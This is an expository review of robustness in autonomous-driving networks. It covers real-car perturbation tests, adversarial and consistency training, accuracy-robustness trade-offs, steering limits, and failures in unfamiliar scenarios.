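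Even a sensible safety measure can be misleading. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 versions of a planner saved at different stages of training. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, and so did those with better comfort scores. The suggested reason for the collision result is that the other vehicles in the recordings could not react. The comfort result is probably due to the many emergencies in the simulated test that called for hard braking. Better scores for progress along the route did predict better driving.

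### 72 perturbations on a real car

The evidence above comes from theory or simulation. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat with cameras, LiDAR and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres. They used corruptions rather than worst-case perturbations. Of these, 41 affected the camera images, such as noise, blur, synthetic weather and colour changes, and 31 affected the LiDAR data, such as missing points, added noise and simulated fog.

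The car ran two separate driving systems. A network modelled on DAVE-2 turned camera images into steering commands. A modular stack called Autoware Mini detected obstacles with LiDAR, used a map to plan a path around them, and steered along that path. Both drove at 20 km/h on parts of the same 450-metre public street, which has three curves, no lane markings, and parked vehicles that partly block the right-hand side.

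Lambertenghi and colleagues tested in three stages. They first applied every perturbation to a recording of 3,840 images and 640 LiDAR scans and measured how much the outputs changed. They then replayed the recording on the car's own computers to see which perturbations could run fast enough for live use. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a LiDAR scan, which is the time between scans. Five camera and eleven LiDAR perturbations were too slow, including a snow simulation that took about 36 seconds per scan. Finally, they applied the remaining perturbations to the live sensor data while the car drove, starting at the highest strength and reducing it only after a failure.

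On the recording, most of the 41 camera perturbations changed the steering little on average, but 40 of the 41 changed the steering-wheel angle by at least a sixth of a turn in at least one frame. On the road, about 15 of the 36 perturbations that could run live caused a failure at the highest strength. The table compares some of the results, where offline error is the mean squared change in steering-wheel angle, in radians, averaged over the five strengths.

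| Camera perturbation | Offline error | Drive at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | completed |
| Image reduced to edges | 0.65 | completed |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | oversteered |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | oversteered |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | collided after 96 per cent of the route |

A high-pass filter keeps fine detail and removes gradual changes in brightness. The offline error of 0.10 on images filtered this way corresponds to a typical deviation of about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. At a common steering ratio of 15 to 1, that is about 1.2 degrees at the road wheels. An error of this size is harmless if it keeps switching between left and right but serious if it stays in one direction, and the offline error can be the same in both cases.

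Measurements from completed drives also show that larger jumps in steering don't necessarily take the car further from its path. The steering jumped about three times as much from one command to the next with simulated lightning as with simulated raindrops, but the car's average distance from its reference path was 0.60 metres with lightning and 1.11 metres with raindrops.

Whether a steering error leads to a failure also depends on where it happens. Camera failures clustered at a few points on the street. Three of these points were in the middle section, where the car oversteered or understeered in a bend or drifted into parked cars after it. On an empty straight, the car would have had room to recover from the same error.

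### How well the recording predicted failure

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the offline and road results with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For the camera network, offline error had a correlation of 0.56 with failure rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64) and 0.50 with jumpy steering. None of the five worst combinations of perturbation and strength on the recording were among the five worst on the road.

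The missing overlap means less than it seems to. The published results list one outcome for each combination of perturbation and strength, so each combination's failure rate is probably either 0 or 100 per cent. About three dozen camera combinations failed, and if they all tie for worst, the choice of five among them is arbitrary. Pass-or-fail outcomes also limit the correlation. If half the drives fail, even an offline score that perfectly separates failures from successes gives only about 0.87. A correlation of 0.56 therefore means the recording gives useful information about risk, but not enough to decide which perturbations are safe to skip on the road.

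With only one drive per setting, it is also hard to tell what caused a particular failure. The offline error was the same at every strength of the high-pass filter, yet the car completed the route at the second-highest strength and collided at the highest. The stronger filter may have caused the collision, or a small difference in how the car entered the last stretch may have. Repeating both drives several times would have helped to identify the cause.

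### Failures without a neural network

The LiDAR stack's perception does not use a neural network, but a tiny change in its input can also cause a large change in its output. It removes the points that belong to the ground, groups the remaining ones with a clustering method called DBSCAN, and draws a box around each group. DBSCAN follows a rule that an engineer can read in a few lines. It joins points that lie within a set distance of each other, provided there are enough of them. If the minimum is five and a distant car returns exactly five points, losing one point means the stack no longer detects the car.

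On the road, 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations that could run live caused a failure at the highest strength, and six caused one at all three strengths. One of the six, impulse noise, corrupts scattered points. It had looked harmless on the recording, where the stack kept 96 per cent of its original detections on average and their positions shifted by at most 7 centimetres. Randomly thinning out the points did much more damage on the recording, leaving 74 per cent of the detections, but the car completed the route at the highest strength.

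Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections, which probably disrupted the planner. In completed drives, the stack detected at least 94 per cent of the vehicles within 5 metres. But at five scans a second, a 6 per cent miss rate means losing a nearby vehicle about once every three seconds, and the car travels more than a metre before the next scan.

Some LiDAR perturbations also took more than 100 milliseconds to compute, and acting on old data can cause a collision by itself. That delay can't explain the failures with impulse noise, which took just over 1 millisecond to compute. Replacing a neural network with readable rules therefore does not remove fragility under mild perturbations.

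### Whether modular stacks fail more predictably

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end camera network is sensitive to small changes because it maps images directly to steering, and that the modular LiDAR stack degrades more predictably because it separates perception from control. In their results, the stack's detections did degrade predictably, nearly always becoming fewer as a perturbation grew stronger. The stack's failures were also more alike, mostly collisions, while the camera network failed in several different ways.

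The claim is much weaker for predicting whether the car will fail, which matters most. Lost detections on the recording had a correlation of 0.40 with failures on the road, lower than the 0.56 for the camera network. The error in the position of detected objects had no clear relationship with failure. Two of the five worst LiDAR combinations appeared in both rankings, compared with none for the camera, but ties are a problem here too.

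The comparison also can't isolate the effect of a modular design. The two systems used different sensors, faced different perturbations at different strengths, and drove slightly different parts of the street. One learned its behaviour from data, while the other followed written rules for detection. A fairer test would give the same camera images to an end-to-end network and to a modular stack with a neural detector. A modular design makes failures easier to trace, but without such a test nobody can say that it makes them easier to foresee.

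### Real rain, mud and glare

In the last experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained the camera network further on a mix of its original images and perturbed copies of them. They then drove the original and retrained networks three times each in five real conditions, along the full length of the street.

| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Retrained network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
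| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network completed all 15 runs, while the original completed only 4, including 3 in normal conditions. In glare, the original network collided in every run, in two of them before covering 15 per cent of the route. With raindrops, it covered between 35 and 61 per cent.

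In the earlier test, the camera network completed its route with synthetic raindrops at the highest strength. The raindrop result shows that passing this test did not mean the network could handle real raindrops. Training on synthetic perturbations still helped in real conditions that they resemble only roughly. In normal driving, this training reduced the car's average distance from its reference path from 1.18 to 1.02 metres and made the steering smoother.

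The difference between 12 of 12 and 1 of 12 completed runs in difficult conditions is too large to be due to chance. But the experiment had no third network that received the same extra training on unaltered images, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the perturbations. Three runs per condition are also too few to estimate how often the retrained network would fail.

The most serious limitation is that Lambertenghi and colleagues trained and tested the camera network on the same 450 metres of street. The training data came from 150 drives in autumn, and the tests took place in winter. The parked cars changed from day to day, but the bends, buildings and kerbs stayed the same. This makes the original network's failures more worrying, because a wet windscreen or low sun was enough to make it fail on a street it had been trained on. The retrained network's 15 successes show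 that it can handle bad conditions on that street, at 20 km/h and without junctions or pedestrian crossings, but they provide no evidence about any other street.

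## Training and design methods that reduce sensitivity

The retraining that helped a real car cope with rain and glare is one of several ways to address sensitivity. Engineers can train or design a network to react less to harmless changes, limit how much a bad output can affect the car, or prove a bound on the output, as with Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing. Training and output limits require no proof about the network, so engineers can use them with networks far too large for a verifier to handle.

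### Training on worst-case perturbations

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low error on the recorded images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S

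where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct output, L for the error and S for the set of permitted perturbations.

In each training step, the program first holds the weights fixed and searches for a harmful perturbation of each image. It starts somewhere within the limit, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the perturbed images. The next step needs a new search because the weights have changed.

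Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in real images, and the correct output equals that value. The functions x₁ and 50x₁ − 49x₂ both have zero error on these images, so their ordinary training loss is the same. If a perturbation can change each pixel by up to 0.01, the first function is wrong by at most 0.01 and the second by up to 0.99. Adversarial training favours the first because it minimizes error on perturbed images.

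Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a five-step search takes roughly six times as much. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks have to be considerably larger. Their best network for handwritten digits was 89 per cent accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs was 46 per cent accurate.

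If the search always found the maximum, a low error would guarantee robustness on the training images. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on individual images, and the final errors clustered closely with no outliers. This suggests that PGD usually gets near the maximum, but they acknowledge that it may miss isolated perturbations that are much worse. The training also covers only perturbations in the set S, so a network trained on changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel has no particular protection against a raindrop that completely changes a hundred pixels.

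### Adversarial training of driving models

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applied adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models that also learn to detect vehicles, map the road and predict motion. Its method perturbs both the images and the data passed between the models' internal modules, and adjusts how much each module's error counts in training. One pass through the training data took a day for UniAD, whose original training takes 20 passes, so the researchers only fine-tuned the already trained model for three passes.

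The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four search methods.

| Model | Training | No perturbation | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | PGD on images | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| UniAD | module-wise | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD | ordinary | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
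| VAD | PGD on images | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD | module-wise | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

Module-wise training reduced the error that AutoAttack added to UniAD from 1.47 metres to 0.50, but raised UniAD's error on unperturbed images by 0.20 metres. VAD benefited much less. Its error under AutoAttack fell by 0.11 metres, while its error on unperturbed images rose by 0.35. PGD training on images made VAD worse in all three columns, even against the kind of attack it had trained on. The choice of S also affected the results. When UniAD trained on perturbations with a limit on the sum of all changes, its error under AutoAttack was 2.68 metres, higher than with ordinary training.

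After module-wise training, VAD's planning error was lower under PGD (0.89) than without any perturbation (1.08). The 0.89 understates the worst case, which must be at least 1.08 because an attack is always allowed to leave the image unchanged. Either the search was weak or it targeted something other than the planning error.

The researchers also tested both models in closed loop in CARLA, using a noise pattern computed in advance. The pattern lowered VAD's driving score from 37.72 to 25.64. After module-wise training, VAD's score under attack was 35.39 according to the paper's table but 26.87 according to its text, so the training recovered either most of the lost score or very little of it. The pattern had lowered UniAD's score only from 39.42 to 37.91, so there was little to recover.

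Changing the network's design can also reduce sensitivity. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) adds attention modules to two steering networks and reports robustness gains of up to 54 and 56 per cent under the one-step gradient-sign attack and PGD.

### Corruptions and consistent outputs

Augmentation with corruptions changes training images at random instead of searching for the change that causes the most error. For each image, the program picks a corruption such as blur, noise or synthetic rain, applies it at a random strength, and keeps the original label. This lowers the average error over the chosen corruptions rather than the worst error, and adds little computation to training. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, considers robustness to corruptions highly relevant to safety, while worst-case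 robustness may be more of a security issue. Training for one does not reliably provide the other. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measures accuracy on clean, worst-case and corrupted images separately because methods that improve one often sharply reduce another.

Consistency training adds a penalty for giving different outputs on an image x and an altered copy x′:

L(f(x), y) + λ(f(x) − f(x′))²

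Suppose the human driver steered 3.3 degrees, and the network outputs 3.0 for the image and 3.6 for a blurred copy. Both outputs are wrong by 0.3 degrees, so the ordinary error doesn't show that blur moved the steering by 0.6 degrees. With λ = 2, the new penalty adds 0.72. A network that always gives the same output would have a penalty of zero, so the ordinary error has to stay in the formula. If λ is too large, the network may learn to ignore changes that matter.

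In *SECURE*, Wang, Wang and Lai (2026) used this approach on CRASH, a network that estimates from dashcam video how likely an accident is. CRASH gives warnings and does not steer. They fine-tuned it with four extra penalties. One penalised changes in the output under a perturbation, which they searched for with 20 steps of PGD, and another penalised differences from the original CRASH's output. The other two applied these same penalties to the network's internal values.

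They compared the result with the original CRASH on two collections of dashcam videos, DAD and CCD. The scores are average precision, which is higher when a network detects more accidents with fewer false alarms.

| Test | DAD: CRASH | DAD: SECURE | CCD: CRASH | CCD: SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.21 | 68.67 | 99.53 | 99.73 |
| Noise in the input features | 63.37 | 68.32 | 99.17 | 99.48 |
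| Noise in the network's weights | 44.73 | 57.61 | 69.26 | 81.45 |

On DAD, input noise lowered CRASH's score by 3.8 points and SECURE's by only 0.35. However, SECURE's training used perturbations found by search, while the tests used random noise, which is usually much weaker. The tests also added this noise to numbers already extracted from each frame, not to the pixels. The last row tests damage to the network, not a change in its input. There is therefore good evidence that SECURE is stable under random noise, but none about the worst case. The comparison also lacks a version of CRASH with the same amount of extra training and no new penalties, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

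### Softer labels and rotated views

Planners that choose from a set of candidate paths can also become sensitive to small input changes because of their training labels. Many train on labels that mark each candidate as safe or unsafe. Two almost identical paths on either side of the safety threshold then get the labels 1 and 0, so the network has to learn a steep change in score between them.

*DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) softens these labels. A second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the original's, scores every candidate, and each label moves toward that score by at most 0.15. If the label is 1 and the copy's score is 0.6, the new label is 0.85. DriveSuprim also chooses in two rounds, first reducing 8,192 candidates to 256 and then scoring those in more detail.

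Only 8 per cent of the human paths in the NAVSIM benchmark turn by more than 30 degrees, so planners have few sharp turns to learn from. Yao and colleagues add rotated views to the training data. They join the images from neighbouring cameras, cut out a shifted section to imitate the view from a car that has turned by up to 30 degrees, and rotate the human path to match.

On the second version of NAVSIM, DriveSuprim scored 87.1, and the earlier planner Hydra-MDP++ scored 85.6 with the same image encoder. DriveSuprim scored 86.4 without the rotated views and 85.6 without the second copy of the network. Its score rose most on turns, from 68.7 to 71.6 on left turns and from 77.7 to 79.7 on right turns, compared with a rise from 87.2 to 88.1 on nearly straight paths.

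None of these benchmark scores measures sensitivity to small perturbations. Rotating the view changes the correct path, so training on rotated views teaches the network to respond to the change rather than ignore it. Softer labels could make the network's own scores change less sharply with the input, but a higher NAVSIM score doesn't show that they did.

### Accuracy and robustness

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. Where accuracy figures were available for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of perturbation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the most robust network classified 78.8 per cent of unperturbed images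 correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the best ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4 grey levels, the robust network's accuracy fell to 62.1 per cent.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one feature equals y 95 per cent of the time. Each of d other features is random, with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 such features, η is 0.03, so each one alone is barely correlated with the label, but their average has the correct sign more than 99 per cent of the time.

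An attacker who can change each value by 2η, or 0.06, can make all the weak features look as if they came from the other class. Suppose a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time without an attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, but the classifier is wrong in only 1 per cent, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attack makes the other 95 per cent of cases look exactly like those cases, so the classifier will follow the weak features at least four fifths of the time and be wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

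The proof is correct, but it may not describe real images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not always produce proper adversarial examples, because if the strong feature already points to the wrong label and the attack makes the weak ones agree with it, that label becomes the most probable one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because a classifier can be both accurate and robust if images of different classes are far enough apart. Driving images that belong to different classes are not always that far apart. In the earlier example, a light turning red changed the image less, by Euclidean length, than faint grain did.

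Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study classifiers whose decision boundaries can take any shape. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the boundary of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the loss of accuracy depends on how many data points lie between the two boundaries, and in the case Tsipras and colleagues study, nearly all the points are close enough to be affected.

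When it works from samples, the proof by Morris and colleagues also needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of input values. For ε = 0.1 and an image of 200 by 66 pixels in three colours, this formula gives a number with more than 59,000 digits. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may therefore exist even though nobody can learn it from the available recordings. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data.

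Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce but lowers it when they are plentiful, which may explain why results on driving tasks differ. SECURE improved slightly on clean data, and the retrained network on the real car drove better in normal conditions, while UniAD and VAD got worse. A loss of ordinary accuracy is therefore common with present methods, but not inevitable.

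### Limits outside the network

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and restrict what the car does with its output. The simplest restriction is a cap on how fast the steering angle can change. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, and a perturbation makes the network output a steering angle of 5 degrees to the right for 0.2 seconds. Without a cap, if the wheels respond instantly, the car turns by 3.6 degrees and drifts 62 centimetres sideways over the next 10 metres. With a cap of 5 degrees a second, the wheels reach only 1 degree before they start to return, so the car turns by 0.7 degrees and drifts 12 centimetres.

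Suppose a child steps into the road 12 metres ahead, and the car has to move 1.5 metres to the side. If the wheels turn to 5 degrees instantly, the car has moved far enough sideways after travelling 9.8 metres. With the cap, the wheels take a second to reach 5 degrees, and the car needs 14.4 metres. It has moved only 0.9 metres sideways when it reaches the child. A cap of 20 degrees a second would let the car clear the child after 11 metres, but would reduce the drift from the bad output only from 62 to 50 centimetres.

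A cap also does little against an error that lasts. After one second of wrong commands, the wheels are at 5 degrees anyway.

A rule-based check can catch lasting errors. It might reject any planned path that leaves the road or passes within a metre of a detected object, and brake instead. But the check depends on the detections, so if it uses the same camera images as the network, a perturbation that hides a cyclist from the network may also hide the cyclist from the check. Interfuser's safety controller did not prevent it from failing in CARLA when blur affected every frame. A rule-based check also has a threshold that a tiny input change can cross, like the clustering rule in the LiDAR stack.

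A second sensor helps most when a separate system processes its data. Transfuser, which processes camera and LiDAR data in one network, still drove poorly when its camera images were blurred. If two separate systems each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. But if heavy rain makes both fail together once in 10,000 cases, the joint failure rate is at least a hundred times higher. The car also needs a rule for what to do when the systems disagree. Braking whenever either one reports an obstacle is cautious, but the car will then stop for the false alarms of both.

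### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can defeat a search without making the network safer. Suppose the car's software rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels. A tiny change to the image usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network then appears robust. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then push pixel values across the rounding thresholds. Yan and Yin use the term "adaptive attack" for a search designed around a particular defence.

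Many early defences failed against better attacks. Tsipras and colleagues wrote in 2018 that many proposed methods of robust training had proved ineffective, citing work by Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Uesato and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks.

Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes results easier to compare. Like any search, AutoAttack can miss changes that cause errors, so the score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The best score for small colour photographs in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.3 per cent, with changes of up to 8 grey levels.

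*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* tests its method against three attacks designed to defeat it. The most harmful one targeted the planned path directly and perturbed the data passed between the model's parts. Module-wise training cut UniAD's error under this attack by 58 per cent, or 3.49 metres, to about 2.5 metres, compared with 1.78 metres under AutoAttack. This attack requires access to the inside of the network, so changes to the camera images alone might do less damage. But the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks, and an outside team might find a stronger attack.

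## From small perturbations to new scenarios

Adversarial training, smoother designs and output limits all deal with input changes that should not affect the driving. The three-step argument, however, ends with a claim about how a network behaves in a situation it was not trained on. Reasoning from small input changes to new situations requires distinguishing three properties.

Local robustness, as defined earlier, concerns only the close surroundings of a single image. Robustness under distribution shift concerns averages. Suppose the training images come from a source P, such as a street in autumn, and the images in use come from a source Q, such as the same street in winter. If c is the cost of the network's driving mistakes, the network is robust to this shift when

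average c under Q ≤ average c under P + a small allowance

Generalising to a new scenario means driving acceptably in a kind of situation missing from the training data, such as a road blocked by a fallen tree. The correct action may be one that no training example demonstrated.

Testing for robustness under distribution shift or for generalisation requires someone to judge how well the car drove, while testing for local robustness does not. Robustness under distribution shift also differs from generalisation. The retrained camera network that coped with rain and glare was robust to a shift in weather, but it had not faced a new scenario in this sense because it drove on the street it had learned from.

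### A network that always drives straight

A network that outputs 1/r = 0 ("straight ahead") for every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so no perturbation can change its output. A change from sun to fog does not affect its steering either. But on a bend with a radius of 50 metres, it is about 1 metre off its line after 10 metres and more than 2 metres off after 15. Perfect local robustness is therefore not sufficient for driving well on new roads, or even on familiar roads with bends.

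A network can also drive well in a new town without being robust to small perturbations. It may respond sharply only to changes aligned with its weights, as in the earlier example with 633,600 pixel values. This sensitivity causes errors in the new town only if the images there differ from the training images in ways that align with those weights.

Results on small perturbations are also weak evidence about new places because images of those places differ much more from the training images. Suppose a tested perturbation changes every pixel value by 2 grey levels, while a typical pixel value in a picture of an unfamiliar street differs by 50 levels from the nearest training image. The second difference is about 25 times as large, and a local proof doesn't cover it. A Lipschitz constant does, but if it limits the steering change to 1 degree for the first difference, it allows 25 degrees for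 the second, which is more than most roads require.

Pixel distance also doesn't measure how new a scenario is. An image of a familiar street at dusk may be as far from the training images as an image of a new scenario, yet need exactly the same steering as in daylight.

### Cues that predict the action without causing it

Besides non-linearity, Zablocki and colleagues list two other obstacles to understanding a driving network: gaps in the training data and spurious correlations that the network may learn to rely on. Both explain failures in new scenarios much more directly than non-linearity does.

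de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an example of such a correlation. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It has a low training error but drives badly, while an identical network trained with the dashboard hidden drives well.

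An invented example shows why training would favour the wrong rule. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for a crossing pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames. The light follows the brake with a delay of one frame, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong twice, once when braking begins and once when it ends. Suppose also that the network fails to recognise the pedestrian in 3 of the 30 frames, so the rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the way" is wrong three times. The error rates are 0.2 per cent for the light rule and 0.3 per cent for the pedestrian rule, so training favours the light rule.

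On the road, the network controls the brake. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake. The light then stays off, and the car never slows down. With the other rule, the car would have lost three frames of braking, or 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the light follows the driver's braking in those too.

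This failure occurs without any perturbation, and robust training might not prevent it. If switching on the light changes its pixels by 200 grey levels, a network trained to resist changes of up to 8 levels can still rely on the light. Such training may even lead the network to rely on the light more than on a pedestrian in dark clothes, because the light is harder to hide with a small change.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to traces of earlier actions, such as those in a record of the car's recent motion. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another team that trained two otherwise identical networks to drive in the video game GTA V, one with this record and one without. The network with the record predicted held-out human driving better. In the game,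 however, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did, needed more than twice as many interventions and collided nearly twice as often, although the collision counts varied widely.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the right cues by experiment. They train one network that can work with any subset of the possible cues, then find the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking the expert about selected situations. For instance, switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake, so the light does not belong in the subset. With n cues there are 2ⁿ subsets, and the method first requires splitting the image into separate cues, which is hard with camera images of real streets.

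Newer planners have similar problems. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) studied a planner that receives the true positions of nearby objects from the CARLA simulator, so poor vision can't explain its mistakes. It learned by copying a rule-based driving program. When the researchers moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road, it planned a path straight into the sign.

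The planner had also learned to use the car's rotation as a cue. The program it copied pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data a turned car always has a clear road. The researchers rotated the car by hand while traffic was still approaching. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. This is the sharp response to a modest input change described in the second step of the argument, but it comes from a regularity in the training data, so an engineer who knew how the program drives could have guessed where to look for it.

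### Situations missing from the data

The same program never drove badly, so its recordings don't show how to recover from dangerous situations. When the car was placed unusually close to an obstacle, the planner didn't make its lane change steeper and planned a path that led to a collision. When the car came within 6 metres of a parked car about to pull out, the planner planned to drive on at 36 km/h. After a crash, it often kept accelerating. The training data included slightly shifted and rotated positions, much like DAVE-2's, but these only reduced the planner's reliance on rotation. Errors that build up in closed loop can bring a car into dangerous situations like these.

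Other situations are missing because they are rare. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at the robotaxi company Waymo on 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles (about 9 million kilometres). An event that happens once every million kilometres would appear about nine times in this data. If each occurrence lasts 10 seconds, the nine together make up one part in 18 million of the recording, so the average error can fall steadily while the network learns nothing about them. An event that happens once every 10 million kilometres has a 41 per cent chance of not appearing at all.

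A network doesn't need an example of every event. If it has learned not to drive into solid objects, it can stop for a fallen wardrobe without having been trained on one. Experiments are needed to determine whether current networks have learned anything this general.

### Early tests in path prediction

The first large tests of this kind were on networks that use a lane map and recent positions to predict where a vehicle will go next. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) tested three such networks, all trained on data from Pittsburgh and Miami. For each scene, they used formulas to bend the road ahead and searched for a version that made the predicted path leave the road.

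In one illustrated version, the lanes swing 12 metres to the side and back every 59 metres, so this is not a small change, and the correct path changes with it. The researchers also slowed the vehicle to a speed at which it could take the sharpest bend,

v = √(μgR)

where μ is the tyre friction, set at 0.7, g is gravity and R is the radius of the bend. The bends in the illustrated road have a radius of about 15 metres at their tightest, which gives a limit of 36 km/h.

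On the original roads, the networks predicted a path that left the road in at most 2 per cent of scenes. On the worst version of each road that the search found, they did so in 63 to 82 per cent. A simple rule-based model that follows the lane centre left the road in 0 per cent of scenes with every version, to the nearest per cent. The search picked the most harmful bend for each scene, so the networks' rates don't show how often they would fail in a new city. But Bahari and colleagues found similar places on public maps of other cities where a network's prediction left the road, including one in New York. Further training on the bent roads cut off-road predictions by 30 per cent without reducing accuracy on the original roads.

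*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reran several prediction models on recorded scenes after deleting the road users who should not matter. To identify them, five people watched each scene and marked every road user who influenced the recording car's driving. The researchers deleted everyone whom none of the five had marked, which left on average only 13 per cent of the road users.

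The models' error changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres on average, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. These averages count both increases and decreases in error, so they don't measure how much worse the models became, and the error fell in many scenes. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a small share. Using more training data reduced the effect, as did deleting irrelevant road users at random during training.

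Some of the models' response to the removals may have been correct. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that people judged the road users one at a time, while the test removed them in groups. If two parked vans block a lane, removing only one makes no difference to the car behind them, but removing both does.

### Unseen towns and objects in closed loop

Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested their planner in a simulated town after removing that town from its training data. Its normalised driving score on 20 long routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The rule-based program it had copied scored 61.55. The planner still covered 83 per cent of its routes on average, compared with 91 per cent when the town was included in training. Nearly 40 per cent of the original data came from that town, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating data from the other towns. The lower score may therefore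 be due partly to less varied training data, not only to the unfamiliar town.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, better isolates the effect of a change. It introduces 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other a version of it that CARLA's standard scenarios lack. The 17 kinds of change include animals in place of pedestrians, unfamiliar obstacles and completely blocked roads. The table gives the percentage of routes that each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

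| Model | Input | Familiar | Changed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras, language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera, language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and LiDAR | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
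| Rule-based program | true simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

On average, the success rates of the seven learned models fell by 15 percentage points, or 22.8 per cent of their original successes. The rule-based program's results show that the changed routes are drivable, but comparing it with the learned models is unfair because the researchers had extended its rules to cover those routes. The average drop depends on which changes the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often cars would fail in a real town.

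The drop in performance depended heavily on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the success rate and the driving score into a single measure. For the four best learned models, it fell by 53.6 per cent when the scenario required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road, and by 33.6 per cent when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout. It fell by only 7.2 per cent when the car had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. Irrelevant additions, such as a crowd standing on the pavement, lowered it least.

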